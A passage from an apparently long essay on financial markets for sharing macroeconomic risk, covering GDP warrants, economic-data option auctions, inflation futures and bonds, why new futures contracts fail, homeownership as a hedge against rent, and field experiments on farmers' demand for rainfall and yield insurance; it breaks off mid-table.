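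In December 2025, holders of 99% of Ukraine's GDP warrants agreed to exchange them for ordinary bonds. *Ukraine clinches deal to restructure $2.6 billion in 'toxic' GDP warrants* (Strohecker, 2025) reports that the new bonds' coupons rise to 7.25% and that holders also received some cash. Holders got $1.34 of new bonds for each dollar of warrants, according to *Ukraine announces restructuring of GDP-linked warrants* (Interfax, 2025). In 2015, creditors had received one dollar of warrants for each dollar of debt they wrote off, so those who kept their warrants got back more than they had given up. Ukraine's Ministry of Finance defends the cost in *Ukraine Completes the Restructuring of GDP-Linked Warrants*, estimating that the warrants could otherwise have required payments of $6–20 billion between 2025 and 2041.

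These cases are better evidence about warrants than about GDP-linked debt in general. All three governments designed their warrants to win over angry creditors, and under Argentina's and Ukraine's formulas, a small difference in measured growth could greatly increase what the government owed. A bond whose coupon moved smoothly with GDP would avoid those jumps, but it would still depend on a statistic that officials revise for years after first publishing it.

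### Auctions of options on economic news

In October 2002, while Argentina was in default, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank tried to create a market in economic statistics with no government as issuer. They began to auction options on figures that were about to be published, starting with non-farm payrolls, the monthly change in American employment outside farming. CNN Money (2002) reported that only hedge funds and institutional investors could take part. The banks later added retail sales, new claims for unemployment benefit, a survey of manufacturers and European consumer prices.

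The usual option paid $1 if the published figure fell within a certain range. The banks set prices by pooling all the orders, much as a racetrack does with bets. Suppose traders stake $2 million on payrolls rising by less than 100,000, $5 million on a rise of 100,000 to 200,000, and $3 million on a larger rise. The pool holds $10 million, and half of it is on the middle range, so an option on that range costs 50 cents and the $5 million buys 10 million of them. If payrolls rise by 150,000, these options pay $1 each, which uses up the pool.

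Nobody has to sell an option on the middle range, because the people who bet on the other ranges are in effect betting against it. A system like this could have helped IG Index in 2004, when its customers wanted to bet on house prices in only one direction at any quoted price. The real auctions had 10 to 20 options on each figure, and traders could name the highest price they would pay. A computer then looked for the set of prices that produced the most trade. *Macroeconomic Derivatives* (Gürkaynak and Wolfers, 2007) reports a fee of one cent per option, up to a tenth of its price.

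The auctions produced good forecasts from the start. PLANSPONSOR, a trade magazine for pension managers, reported that the first two implied that payrolls would fall by 38,000 and 18,000, while economists surveyed by Bloomberg expected a rise of 7,000. The published figure was a fall of 43,000.

Gürkaynak and Wolfers compared the auctions with a survey of professional forecasters for 153 economic releases up to July 2005. The auctions' average error was about 5% smaller. When a regression used both forecasts to predict the published figures, the survey added nothing useful to the auction price. The auctions had an advantage because they took place on the morning of the release, up to a week after the survey, but the result held when the two economists allowed for recent movements in share and bond prices. *Economic derivatives*, a 2007 Bank for International Settlements article by Gadanecz,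 Moessner and Upper, looked only at payrolls over a slightly longer period and found the two kinds of forecast about equally accurate.

Traders could also use the prices to estimate the likelihood of an unusual result, which they couldn't do from a survey average. In May 2005, the auction prices implied a 0.72% rise in retail sales excluding cars, compared with 0.5% in the survey. They also implied a chance of about 22% that the rise would be at least 1.07%, the figure officials later announced. Across all the auctions, results occurred about as often as the prices implied.

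Prices can be this close to true probabilities only if traders are paying almost nothing for insurance. Gürkaynak and Wolfers explain that the risks were too small for a premium to matter. A typical surprise in payrolls, by far the most important figure they studied, moved American share prices by only 0.37%. In the mean-variance model, with γ at 3, an investor would pay about 0.002% of their wealth to avoid that risk, or $2 on a portfolio of $100,000. The options expired as soon as the figure came out, so they were no help to someone afraid of losing their job in a recession over the next two years, which is the kind of risk Shiller had wanted people to be able to share through markets.

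Even large investors had little reason to use the options as a hedge. A bond fund worries about the payroll report's effect on bond prices, which also depends on how the central bank reacts. Gadanecz and colleagues found that payroll surprises explained less than half of the movement in short-term interest-rate swaps on report days, and about 1% of the movement in share prices. A speculator with a good payroll forecast could bet on it directly in the auctions, but a fund that bought the same options would keep most of its risk. It could hedge more completely by selling bond futures, which were also much easier to trade.

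Well-informed traders need someone who will accept a small average loss in return for protection. Few such hedgers came to the auctions, so most of the participants were professionals betting against each other. When CME Group announced in 2005 that it would host the auctions, it quoted a Goldman Sachs executive who said that volume had nearly tripled in a year. But in 2006 the average payroll auction was still worth only about $9 million. *Economic derivatives debut* had reported $19 million for the first two auctions together, though the two figures may not measure exactly the same thing.

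The auctions later stopped. Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2012), in *Prediction Markets for Economic Forecasting*, presume that volume was too low to make them profitable. Under the original fees, a $9 million auction could bring in at most $900,000, from which the organisers had to pay for staff, computing and the use of a patented pricing method. Other attempts did worse. HedgeStreet, the site that had offered $10 bets on house prices, stopped listing payroll contracts in February 2007 (HedgeStreet, *Temporary de-listing of Binary Nonfarm Payrolls contracts*, 2007). CME Group launched payroll futures in 2008 and withdrew them three years later. None had ever traded, according to CME Group's *Delisting of Nonfarm Payroll Futures and Options Effective Monday, December 5, 2011* (2011). Event contracts have since revived trading on these statistics.

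The auctions benefited the public, since anyone could learn from the prices. But the forecasts were only slightly better than those from a free survey, and the organisers earned nothing from them beyond the trading fees.

### Futures on consumer prices

Inflation affects nearly everyone who has lent or saved money. After 24 years of 3% inflation, a retired teacher's fixed pension of $30,000 buys only about half as much. A company with fixed-rate debts gains from the same inflation, because it repays them in money that is worth less. So there should be traders for both sides of a contract on inflation.

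The Coffee, Sugar and Cocoa Exchange in New York launched futures on the American consumer price index in June 1985, and they failed within about a year. The public knew the index well, and officials did not revise the version that contracts normally use. Brian Horrigan, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, called the contract "the inflation hedge that won't grow" in the subtitle of a 1987 article.

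The timing was poor because American inflation had fallen from more than 13% in 1980 to below 4% in 1985, and a collapse in the price of oil took it below 2% in 1986. People who no longer feared inflation had little reason to pay for protection against it. As with house prices, dealers also had no good way to hedge. Much of a consumer price index consists of services such as housing, haircuts and hospital care, which nobody can buy and store, and the United States government had not yet issued inflation-linked bonds that dealers could hold instead.

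That obstacle was gone by February 2004, when the Chicago Mercantile Exchange launched its own inflation futures, because the Treasury had been selling inflation-linked bonds for seven years. Yet Gürkaynak and Wolfers described the contract as thinly traded in 2005, and it never became popular. Each contract covered inflation over three months. A pension fund with thirty years of payments to protect would have needed a long series of them, and it could already buy a government bond that protected it for the whole period. Dealers' ability to hedge was evidently not enough to make the futures succeed.

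### Inflation-linked bonds and the swaps that grew beside them

Britain began issuing inflation-linked bonds in 1981, and at first only pension funds could buy them. These funds had a clear need for the bonds because many British pensions rise with prices. Canada followed in 1991 and the United States in 1997.

The principal of an American inflation-linked bond rises with the consumer price index, and the coupon is a fixed percentage of that principal. A $1,000 bond with a 2% coupon pays $20 a year at first. If prices double over its life, the coupon rises to $40 and the government repays $2,000 at the end, which buys what $1,000 bought at the start. The owner never has to post margin or replace an expiring contract. The owner must pay the full price up front, but pension funds have money to invest anyway.

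If an ordinary government bond yields 4.5% and an inflation-linked one yields 2%, they earn about the same when inflation averages 2.5%. Investors who dislike inflation risk may accept a slightly lower return on the linked bond, which saves the government money. But if they also demand extra yield because the linked bond is harder to resell, the saving shrinks or becomes a loss. American inflation-linked bonds seem to have carried a sizeable extra yield for this reason in their early years. The Treasury kept selling them, and the extra yield fell as the market grew. The extra return that investors demanded on Argentina's GDP-linked warrants because they were new also fell after 2005, but the country had already handed out the warrants and did not go on to sell GDP-linked debt at the better price.

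Banks then built a market in inflation swaps around these bonds. Suppose a pension fund and a dealer agree a ten-year swap on $10 million at 2.5%. At the end, the fund owes the dealer what $10 million would have earned at 2.5% a year, or $2.8 million, and the dealer owes the fund $10 million times the percentage rise in prices. If prices have risen by 40%, the dealer owes $4 million, so the fund receives a net $1.2 million. If prices have risen by only 10%, the dealer owes $1 million, so the fund pays a net $1.8 million.

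To protect itself, the dealer can borrow money and buy inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with what it owes the fund. It may also find companies that want the opposite deal from the pension fund's. A British water company, for instance, has long been able to raise its charges with inflation, so it can promise to pay more when prices are higher. The fund's contract with the dealer can specify the dates and amounts the fund needs, which government bonds may not match. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) notes that inflation swaps and options normally cover a year or more, whereas the event contracts it studies concern the next monthly figure.

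An exchange can write the rules of a contract, bring traders together and guarantee payment, but it doesn't normally take a side itself. If nobody wants to sell inflation protection on the opening day, no trading takes place. The American government, by contrast, sold billions of dollars of inflation-linked bonds at its first auction in 1997 and has held regular auctions since. It was worth fund managers and banks learning to value the bonds because they knew that more were coming. Most governments also have a group of banks that must bid at their auctions or quote prices afterwards, in return for privileges in the wider bond market.

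Investors trusted the government to collect taxes, so it could promise payments thirty years ahead without either side posting margin. That trust also made the bonds useful to dealers, who could treat an inflation-linked bond as a nearly certain stream of payments tied to inflation. Dealers could not use Greek and Ukrainian warrants this way, because the payments depended on the risk of default and the contracts' detailed terms as well as on growth.

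Even a large bond market depends on the issuer's willingness to keep selling. Canada stopped selling inflation-linked bonds in November 2022. The government cited weak demand and wanted to concentrate on bonds that more investors would trade, but pension investors objected that they still needed protection from inflation. Germany began issuing linked bonds in 2006 and stopped in 2024, after high inflation had added billions of euros to what it owed on them. Britain still issues them, but their share of its new borrowing has fallen from about a quarter to around a tenth. Many of the company pension schemes that used to buy them have closed to new members and need less protection every year.

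A government that stops issuing inflation-linked bonds after an inflation shock may be misjudging them. These bonds are supposed to cost more when prices jump, as GDP-linked bonds are in a boom, and tax revenue usually rises at the same time. But a finance minister has to explain the higher interest bill immediately, while the savings in quieter years attract little notice. Ukraine faced a harsher version of this problem, because its formula required payments when the country had no money to spare.

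In the United States, inflation futures and inflation-linked bonds used essentially the same consumer price index, so the quality of the statistic can't explain why the futures failed and the bonds survived. Low inflation hurt the 1985 futures, but the market for linked bonds grew even though inflation was low again in the late 1990s. The bonds had a seller from the first day, suited the long horizons of the people who wanted protection, and gave dealers something to hedge with. It is hard to say which of these mattered most, because the Treasury supplied all of them at once.

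GDP is harder to use than inflation, as Argentina's change of base year showed, so a regular issuer might not be enough to create a similar market. Borensztein and Mauro warned in 2004 that financial innovation often requires official intervention. No large government with good credit has yet issued GDP-linked bonds regularly, so we don't know whether investors would still demand a high premium once they were used to them.

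## Does a lack of liquidity keep useful contracts from starting?

The American Treasury could start a market in inflation-linked bonds because it sold billions of dollars of them whether or not anyone else was trading. An exchange that lists a new futures contract usually has no seller like that. A hedger who looks at the contract on its first day sees few offers at poor prices, and may decide to wait until more people are trading. Shiller thought this was the main reason house-price futures stayed small. If so, a contract could be useful to thousands of people and still fail because each of them waits for the others to trade first.

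### Why traders go where others trade

A large order moves the price less in a busy market than in a thin one, so each new trader slightly lowers the cost of trading for everyone else. But traders have no reason to count that benefit when deciding whether to join. *Trading Volume and Asset Liquidity* (Pagano, 1989) models traders who must guess how many others will join, because the cost of trading depends on it.

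Suppose 1,000 firms would each gain $100 a year from hedging with a certain contract, and that trading costs each firm $30,000 divided by the number of firms that trade. If all of them trade, each pays $30 and ends up $70 better off. If only 100 trade, each pays $300 to gain $100, so some leave, which raises the cost for the rest until they leave too. Firms at least break even only when 300 or more trade. A firm that expects fewer than 300 will stay away, and if every firm expects this, none will trade, which confirms the expectation. Together they give up $70,000 a year, but a firm that traded alone would pay $30,000 to gain $100.

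Both outcomes are stable, and according to Pagano, which one occurs depends on what traders initially expect of each other. If two markets cost the same to use, trade ends up in just one of them. If the costs differ, large traders may use a separate market or look for a partner privately, as British institutions did when they arranged property swaps.

Futures trading in the United States is about as concentrated as this theory predicts. In *A Half-Century of Product Innovation and Competition at U.S. Futures Exchanges*, Gorham and Kundu sorted futures into groups of near-identical contracts, such as all those on silver. In all but three years between 1956 and 2010, the leading contract averaged at least 95% of its group's trading.

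A contract that starts later can still become the leader. In July 1981 three exchanges launched futures on certificates of deposit, which are tradable receipts for money left with a bank for a fixed period. The New York Futures Exchange started on the 9th, the Chicago Board of Trade on the 22nd and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange on the 29th. *Case Studies on the Success or Failure of Futures Contracts* (Till, 2015) reproduces figures showing that the Mercantile Exchange traded an average of about 5,100 contracts a day and the others about 900 each. Within two years trading at the other two had stopped. Gorham and Kundu point out that the Mercantile Exchange already had a busy market in futures on Treasury bills (short-term government debt), so its market makers could hedge on the same trading floor. They could therefore quote better prices from the start, which attracted more traders.

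### How a market maker's spread can stop trade

A market maker buys at one price, the bid, and sells at a higher price, the ask. The difference, called the spread, has to cover the market maker's time and the risk of holding contracts that nobody else wants yet. But *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) showed that a spread would exist even if these costs were zero and competition eliminated all profit, because some customers know more than the market maker does. They buy when the ask is too low and sell when the bid is too high, so the market maker loses money to them and has to recover it from everyone else.

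One of their examples is a share that will turn out to be worth either $11 or $1. The chance of $11 is one in five, so the share is worth $3 on average. Insiders know which value is correct, but the other customers don't. The most these customers would pay depends on how much they want the share, and ranges evenly from nothing to $6.

If one customer in ten is an insider, the market maker breaks even with an ask of $3.39. Out of every 1,000 customers, an average of 20 are insiders who buy because they know the share is worth $11, and the market maker loses $7.61 to each of them, or about $152 in total. About 392 of the other customers also buy, each paying 39 cents more than the share's average value, which offsets that loss. If two customers in ten are insiders, the market maker has to raise the ask to $4.08 to break even, and only about a third of the other customers will pay that much.

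At three in ten, the market maker can't break even at any ask. Raising the ask reduces the loss on each sale to an insider but drives away the customers whose money would cover that loss. The market maker can still buy shares in this example, but Glosten and Milgrom show that under other assumptions both sides of the market can close.

A closed market tends to stay closed. While people trade, the market maker learns from their orders, and the spread shrinks as the price comes to reflect what the insiders know. In a version of the example where the other customers will trade at any price, doubling a small share of insiders roughly doubles the spread but cuts the learning time to about a quarter. Once trade stops, the market maker learns nothing from orders, and the market can reopen only if the insiders leave or their information comes out some other way. Glosten and Milgrom conclude that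 everyone could gain if the market maker accepted losses on some trades and made up for them on others. One way to do this would be to give the market maker some monopoly power but limit the spread.

An index of house prices or national income has few insiders in the legal sense, but in this model an insider can be someone who is better at interpreting public information. Whether the market closes depends on how many such people there are compared with hedgers, and on how badly the hedgers need to trade. The market never closes if hedgers will pay almost any price, but a modest number of experts may be enough to close it if hedgers can easily do without the contract. CME Group's payroll futures, which never traded, may have had this problem. Their natural users were professional forecasters, and a market maker would have had few hedgers from whom to recover its losses to them.

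### When a cheap substitute is good enough

Many hedgers can avoid an illiquid contract by using a liquid one on something similar. In *Success and failure of futures contracts*, Black (1986) treated this kind of cross-hedge as the main competitor of a new contract. The new contract fits the hedger's risk better, but it usually costs more to trade at first. It will attract hedgers only if the extra protection is worth more than the extra cost.

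The mean-variance model used earlier for regional incomes can put numbers on this choice. Take a hedger with a risk aversion of 4, slightly higher than before, whose wealth varies by 10% a year. Without a hedge, the risk costs the hedger

4/2 × 0.1² = 2.0% of wealth.

A hedge sized to minimize variance removes a share of the variance equal to the square of its correlation with the hedger's risk. A contract written on that exact risk might have a correlation of 0.95, which removes about 90% of the variance. A liquid substitute with a correlation of 0.8 removes 64%.

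| Percentage points of wealth | Exact contract | Liquid substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of risk removed | 1.8 | 1.28 |
| Cost of trading | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| Net gain | 0.3 | 1.23 |

A hedger with $1 million in wealth gains about $3,000 from the exact contract and $12,300 from the substitute. The exact contract becomes the better choice only if its trading cost falls from 1.5 points to less than about 0.57, which requires hedgers to switch from the substitute. Suppose the cost is 1.5 points with 100 traders and is inversely proportional to their number. No one would have a reason to switch until the contract had about 260 traders. If 1,000 switched together, the cost would fall to 0.15 points and each would gain about 0.4 points more than with the substitute.

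The hedgers lose only those 0.4 points by failing to coordinate. The exact contract removes 1.8 points of risk, but the substitute already provides most of that benefit. A long list of failed contracts can therefore exaggerate how much protection people are missing.

Several failures fit Black's account. In 1977 the Chicago Board of Trade launched futures on commercial paper (short-term company debt), but they averaged only 99 trades a day. Till cites the economist William Silber's explanation that Treasury bill futures hedged commercial paper about as well. Exchanges repeatedly tried to offer wheat futures for the Pacific Northwest, but merchants there preferred Chicago wheat futures, which tracked their local price imperfectly but cost very little to trade. In 1973 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange opened futures on bags of Canadian silver coins, then closed them after 13 months because ordinary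 silver futures served nearly the same purpose.

Workers have no comparable substitute for a contract on their wages. Even the strongest correlation with domestic financial assets that Athanasoulis and colleagues cite, −0.43, would let a worker remove at most 18% of the variance. In the example above, a substitute this poor would be worth only about 0.3 points after costs, roughly the same as the exact contract at its high starting price. Competition from liquid substitutes therefore explains the failure of commercial paper futures much better than it explains the absence of claims on national income.

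### The mortgage futures that lost to Treasury bonds

In October 1975 the Chicago Board of Trade launched the first interest-rate futures in the United States so that mortgage lenders, among others, could protect themselves against a rise in interest rates. The futures were on securities that pass homeowners' mortgage payments on to investors and are guaranteed by a federal agency, the Government National Mortgage Association (GNMA). Trading in the futures grew for six years and then fell almost to zero.

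Sellers of the futures could choose which GNMA securities to deliver, including ones with different interest rates. The exchange adjusted the price for these differences, but not perfectly, so sellers delivered whichever was cheapest under the rules. *Requiem for a Market* (Johnston and McConnell, 1989) found that the right to choose was often worth more than 5% of the futures price and at one point 19%.

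Letting sellers choose among several securities can make a contract more attractive because it increases the supply they can deliver. But it also meant that the futures price followed the cheapest security, while lenders mostly needed to hedge new mortgages at current interest rates. Suppose rates rise and a lender's new securities lose 8% of their value, but the cheapest security loses only 5%. A lender who has sold futures on the same amount recovers 5% and bears the other 3%. The lender could sell more futures, but the right number changes whenever a different security becomes the cheapest.

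The Board of Trade launched futures on Treasury bonds, the government's long-term debt, in August 1977. Trading in them grew much heavier after October 1979, when the Federal Reserve changed its policy and interest rates began to swing widely. Johnston and McConnell found that in the years when GNMA futures lost most of their trading volume, Treasury bond futures were the better hedge for newly issued GNMA securities. They concluded that the GNMA contract failed because its delivery rules made it a poor hedge.

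GNMA futures started nearly two years before Treasury bond futures and had an established group of traders, but they still failed. Mortgage lenders moved to Treasury bond futures, which they wouldn't have done if traders simply went wherever others had gone before. Treasury bond futures were the better hedge, but they were also cheap to trade because many people who didn't hold mortgages used them. It is hard to tell how much each advantage contributed.

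The Board of Trade's later attempts are more revealing because they failed even after it changed the design. Gorham and Kundu count twelve mortgage contracts at the exchange, none of them successful. Nothaft, Lekkas and Wang (1995), in *The failure of the mortgage-backed futures contract*, applied Black's approach to one of the later versions and blamed its failure on good cross-hedges and a lack of liquidity. Asset Securitization Report's *MBS Futures Market* describes another attempt, designed around the mortgage rates at which lenders were issuing most securities. That design should have solved much of the original problem. An analyst interviewed for GlobalCapital's *CBOT MBS Contract Could Face Tough Future, Say Traders* saw some advantages in the contract but expected its lack of liquidity to outweigh them.

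### How many new futures survive

Most new futures contracts fail, although the proportion depends on how success is defined. Silber's 1981 study counted a contract as successful if it traded at least 10,000 times in its third year. Black used the *Wall Street Journal*'s standard for listing a contract, 1,000 trades a day and 5,000 contracts open, which requires 25 times the volume. Dennis Carlton's 1984 study of American futures from 1921 to 1983 measured how long contracts lasted and found that failures usually came soon after launch.

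Later researchers counted more contracts. Rausser and Bryant (2004), in *Contract Market Viability*, cite work by Joost Pennings and Raymond Leuthold that applied Silber's test to commodity contracts of the 1990s. *Competition and innovation in U.S. futures markets* (2008) used regulators' records to check which of the futures ever launched in the United States were still trading. Gorham and Kundu's sample, the most detailed, covers 916 contracts launched over 55 years.

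| Study | Contracts | Test | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silber | 130 launched 1960–77 | 10,000 trades in third year | 75% |
| Black | 25 financial futures launched 1975–82 | Still trading in 1985 | 64% |
| Pennings and Leuthold | Commodity contracts launched 1994–98 | Silber's test | 58% |
| *Competition and innovation in U.S. futures markets* | All American futures launched | Still trading | 59% |
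| Gorham and Kundu | 916 launched 1956–2010 | Any trades in fifth year | Just over half |

The last figure is uncertain, because one of Gorham and Kundu's breakdowns gives 62%. Half of the contracts they studied lasted three years or less, and 104 traded fewer than 100 times in total. Five contracts each traded more than a billion times.

More than half of the 916 contracts were copies of another exchange's product or variations on one the same exchange already offered. When one of these fails, hedgers can usually go on using the original, so the failure is weak evidence about missing markets. The contracts that Gorham and Kundu class as true innovations are better evidence. Of these, 48% had no trades in their fifth year and 19% had more than a million.

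Cavanaugh and Penick (2014), in *The Lifecycle of Exchange-traded Derivatives*, tested more directly whether thin markets stay thin. They used records of American futures, options and some swaps since the 1950s to estimate how likely a contract was to move from one level of trading to another. Between 1970 and 2000, a contract with no trades in one year had an 80–95% chance of having none in the next. In most decades, a contract with more than a million trades had an 80–90% chance of staying above a million. We would expect this pattern if markets tended to settle at either of Pagano's two outcomes, but also if some contracts were useful every year and others never were.

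In the 2000s, the chance that a contract with no trades one year would have none the next fell to about 70%. Exchanges were moving from trading floors to computers around this time, so a new contract no longer needed its own floor space and staff. After a change in the law in 2000, an exchange could also list a contract the day after certifying that it met the rules. Cheaper listing gave contracts more time to find traders, but it also encouraged exchanges to list more contracts that few people wanted. The typical contract traded less in the 2000s than in the 1980s.

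### Contracts that did start from nothing

Every futures market began with no traders, so a lack of liquidity at the start can be overcome. When the New York Mercantile Exchange launched natural gas futures in April 1990, 918 contracts traded on the first day. Till reports that by 2015 more than 270,000 traded a day. The American government had controlled gas prices for decades, and by 1990 it was removing the last of those controls, so producers and large users now faced a price risk they had never needed to hedge before.

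Currency futures are an even better test, because two exchanges tried them about two years apart. A New York exchange launched futures on nine currencies in April 1970, when governments still fixed their exchange rates, and the contracts failed. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange launched futures on seven currencies in 1972, after the fixed-rate system had begun to collapse. According to Gorham and Kundu, the Chicago contracts took about seven years to become heavily traded, but six of the seven survived. Both exchanges had to attract traders to an empty market, but only the one whose customers faced a serious currency risk succeeded.

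A market can also lose liquidity because fewer people need the market. Trading in American cotton futures was well established until the mid-1950s, when it dropped sharply. The government had begun to pay the cost of holding cotton for export, so merchants no longer had large stocks to hedge. The market became illiquid after the merchants left, but someone who saw its few traders and poor prices a few years later might have blamed illiquidity for the lack of hedging.

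Heavy promotion doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In the mid-1980s the two large Chicago exchanges each spent about $1 million marketing futures on indices of over-the-counter shares, which investors bought from dealers instead of on a stock exchange. Both contracts failed. The Board of Trade's version, on the Nasdaq 100 index, failed within about a year, but when the Mercantile Exchange launched futures on the same index in 1996, they became a lasting success. By then technology companies had grown enormously, and many more investors had money in them. A researcher who studied only the first launch might have concluded that the contract was useless, or that traders had failed to coordinate, when the main problem was that it launched too early.

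Waiting may not be enough if a rival is already established. In 2004 and 2005 an American subsidiary of Eurex, a large German exchange, listed six futures on Treasury bonds and notes to compete with the Chicago Board of Trade. All six stopped trading within a couple of years. ELX, a new exchange, entered the same market in 2009 and did much better at first, with each of its contracts trading more than a million times in 2010. Some of the largest trading firms owned ELX and wanted to push down Chicago's fees. Gorham and Kundu think these firms probably sent some of their orders there. A group of large traders can therefore agree to move to a new exchange together, which would be much harder for a thousand small hedgers.

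Investors' returns may also help explain why markets fail. *An Index of Commodity Futures Returns Since 1871* (Janardanan, Qiao and Rouwenhorst, 2026) covers 230 American commodity contracts, including many that no longer exist. Buyers of a broad mix of these futures earned about 5.5% a year more than they would have on safe government debt. A common explanation, which goes back to John Maynard Keynes, is that more producers want to sell futures than consumers want to buy them, so producers have to pay investors to take the other side. The paper also found that contracts with poor returns for investors were less likely to survive. Some contracts may therefore fail because hedgers won't pay enough to keep investors interested, and a better trading system wouldn't change that.

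Illiquidity is the most plausible explanation for a missing contract when hedgers have no good substitute, both sides would trade at a reasonable price, and trading costs would fall quickly as more people joined. House-price futures meet the first condition and perhaps the third, but their history gives little sign that both sides would trade at a reasonable price. If the potential gains were large, an exchange or a bank would have a reason to pay the early traders' costs and recover the money later. In the example of the 1,000 firms, the exchange or bank could spend up to $30,000 on a first year of cheap trading and then charge each firm $50 a year, leaving everyone better off. It might hold back if it feared that a rival would copy the contract before it had recovered its costs, or if it doubted that the firms wanted to hedge at all.

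## Do people want to hedge the risks that economists want them to hedge?

A bank that paid for a year of cheap trading would lose its money if the thousand firms didn't want the contract even at a low price. Economists who propose new contracts often measure how large a risk is and assume that people want to be rid of it. But people may already have something that offsets the risk, or protection may cost more than it is worth to them. They may also want protection but be unable to pay for it when the premium is due. The contract would sell poorly in all of these cases, but in some of them it would still be useful.

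### A house is also a hedge against rent

Few homeowners have ever tried to hedge the value of their house, and *Owner-Occupied Housing as a Hedge Against Rent Risk* (Sinai and Souleles, 2005) offers a reason. Everyone has to live somewhere, and owners have paid for their housing in advance for as many years as they stay, while tenants pay whatever the market rent turns out to be. If house prices fall because rents have fallen, the owner loses wealth, but housing also becomes cheaper.

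In their model, a household lives in one city for some years and then in another for the same length of time, and either rents in both or owns in both. A tenant faces a new rent every year, while an owner faces an uncertain price only when selling the first house, buying the second and later selling it. A longer stay exposes the tenant to more changes in rent and delays the owner's sales. If the household discounts the future by 4% a year, an $80,000 loss counts as about $71,000 if it is three years away and $35,000 if it is twenty years away. With realistic settings, more volatile rents make owning more attractive to anyone who expects to stay in each house for more than four years.

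Moving doesn't necessarily expose an owner to much risk either. Suppose a family sells a $400,000 house and buys one that used to cost the same in another city. If prices have fallen by 20% at home and 15% in the new city, the family loses $80,000 on the sale, saves $60,000 on the purchase and is $20,000 worse off. If prices have risen by the same percentages, it is $20,000 better off. Now suppose the family had sold futures on the full value of its first house. It would end up $60,000 ahead after the fall and $60,000 behind after the rise, so the hedge would have tripled its risk. This situation is common because people tend to move between cities whose prices rise and fall together, as Sinai and Souleles found in *Can Owning a Home Hedge the Risk of Moving?*

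If people buy houses partly to avoid changes in rent, those who expect to stay should be especially keen to own where rents are volatile. Sinai and Souleles tested this using data on about 40,000 households in 44 American metropolitan areas. Households that were likely to stay owned their homes more often than those likely to move, and the gap was 3 to 4 percentage points wider in areas with volatile rents. For the same expected rents, house prices were also 2 to 4% higher where rent variance was one standard deviation greater.

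These results suggest that people value the protection a house gives them, but not that everyone would refuse a contract on its price. The model also leaves out limits on borrowing. A family with a $320,000 mortgage on a $400,000 house would have no deposit for its next home after a 20% fall, however cheap that home had become. Owners who plan to sell and not buy again are also exposed. House-price futures could still help these owners, who are a much smaller group than all homeowners.

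Nobody sells tenants a swap of variable rent for fixed rent over many years, and the usual substitute is buying a house. Sinai and Souleles suspect that the swap would be hard to enforce, because a tenant could escape it by moving out when rents fell.

### When all the hedgers want to sell

Owners who do want to hedge need someone to take the other side, and investors will want to be paid for it. Take 1,000 families, each with a $400,000 house that makes up 27% of its net worth, an average for American owners that Sinai and Souleles cite. Suppose an index tracks these houses perfectly and varies by 10% a year. In the mean-variance model with γ at 3, the most a family would pay each year for its first dollar of protection is

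3 × 0.27 × 0.1² = 0.0081 dollars, or 0.81%.

Each additional dollar of protection is worth less than the one before because less risk remains, and the last one is worth nothing. Suppose investors want at least 0.27% a year to take on the risk, and more as they take on more of it.

| Yearly premium | Protection the families want | Protection investors will supply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400 million | None |
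| 0.27% | $267 million | None |
| 0.54% | $133 million | $133 million |
| 0.81% | None | $267 million |

The market settles at 0.54%, and each family protects a third of its house for $720 a year. But if investors wanted at least 1%, no one would trade, even though every family dislikes the risk and the contract works perfectly.

A premium above 1% is quite plausible, because house prices often fall in recessions, when investors are already losing money on their shares. The premium on commodity futures has been several times higher, although commodity prices vary more than house prices. The example is also generous about what protection is worth to families. In Sinai and Souleles's data, house prices varied by only about 6% a year, which would reduce the value of the first dollar of protection to 0.29%. A family with its entire net worth in the house would pay up to 3% in the original example,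 but it would have very little cash for margin.

The gap would matter less if there were hedgers on both sides. If people saving for a first home wanted $133 million of protection against rising prices, they could trade with the owners without any investors. Currency markets are enormous even though hedgers in them often have to pay someone to trade with them. Nick Whitaker and Zachary Mazlish explain in *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (Works in Progress, 2024) that large companies trade currencies to reduce risk while hedge funds take the other side to earn a return, so both can gain.

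If the premium fairly compensates investors for the risk and hedgers still won't pay it, hedgers can bear the risk more cheaply than investors can, and the contract isn't useful. But the premium may instead be high because few investors understand the product, in which case it could fall as they gain experience, as it did for American inflation-linked bonds.

### Farmers who wanted insurance but did not buy it

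Crop insurance is useful for studying demand because researchers can offer the same policy to different farmers on different terms. In *Barriers to Household Risk Management*, Cole, Giné and colleagues (2013) did this with rainfall insurance in two Indian states where 89% of households called drought their most important risk. The policies paid out when a nearby weather station recorded too little rain.

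In Andhra Pradesh the study covered 1,047 landowning households, and in 2006 the researchers picked 700 of them at random for a visit from an insurance educator. The educator paid some households 100 rupees for their time, roughly the price of one policy, and others 25 rupees. The larger payment raised the share that bought insurance by about 40 percentage points, and by more among the poor. The obvious explanation is that households lacked cash, though some may have felt obliged to buy from someone who had just paid them.

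Trust also mattered. On some visits, a local agent of BASIX, a microfinance lender, introduced the educator and vouched for them. This raised purchases by 10 percentage points among households that already knew BASIX and had no clear effect on the rest. Many farmers also found the policy unfamiliar, and only 23% could show how long a given number of millimetres was. But a short lesson on how millimetres of rainfall relate to soil moisture made no difference to sales.

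The following year, in Gujarat, the researchers gave 1,413 households random discounts. A 10% cut in price raised purchases by 10–12%. In one district, the largest discount cut the price to 14 rupees for a policy that, based on past rainfall, would have paid about 24 rupees a year on average. Only 47% of households bought it. In both states, nearly everyone who bought insurance bought only one policy, far too little to protect a season's income. The most risk-averse households were less likely to buy, the opposite of what the mean-variance model predicts. Cole and colleagues suggest that cautious people may not want to experiment with a product they don't understand.

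Another drawback of ordinary insurance is that farmers must pay the premium at planting, when money is short, and receive any payout only after the harvest. Casaburi and Willis (2018), in *Time versus State in Insurance*, tested how much this matters by working with a company that buys sugar cane from about 80,000 small farmers in western Kenya. The company already supplied fertiliser and other inputs on credit and deducted repayment from what it paid farmers for their harvest, so it could collect an insurance premium in the same way.

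The policy paid if yields on both the farmer's plot and the surrounding field fell below 90% of their predicted level. It covered half the loss beyond that point, up to a fifth of the plot's predicted output. The full price was at or slightly below the average payout. Casaburi and Willis randomly assigned 605 farmers to one of three sets of terms.

| Terms | Share who bought |
|---|---|
| Full price, paid at the start | 5% |
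| 30% discount, paid at the start | 6% |
| Full price plus 1% interest a month, paid at harvest | 72% |

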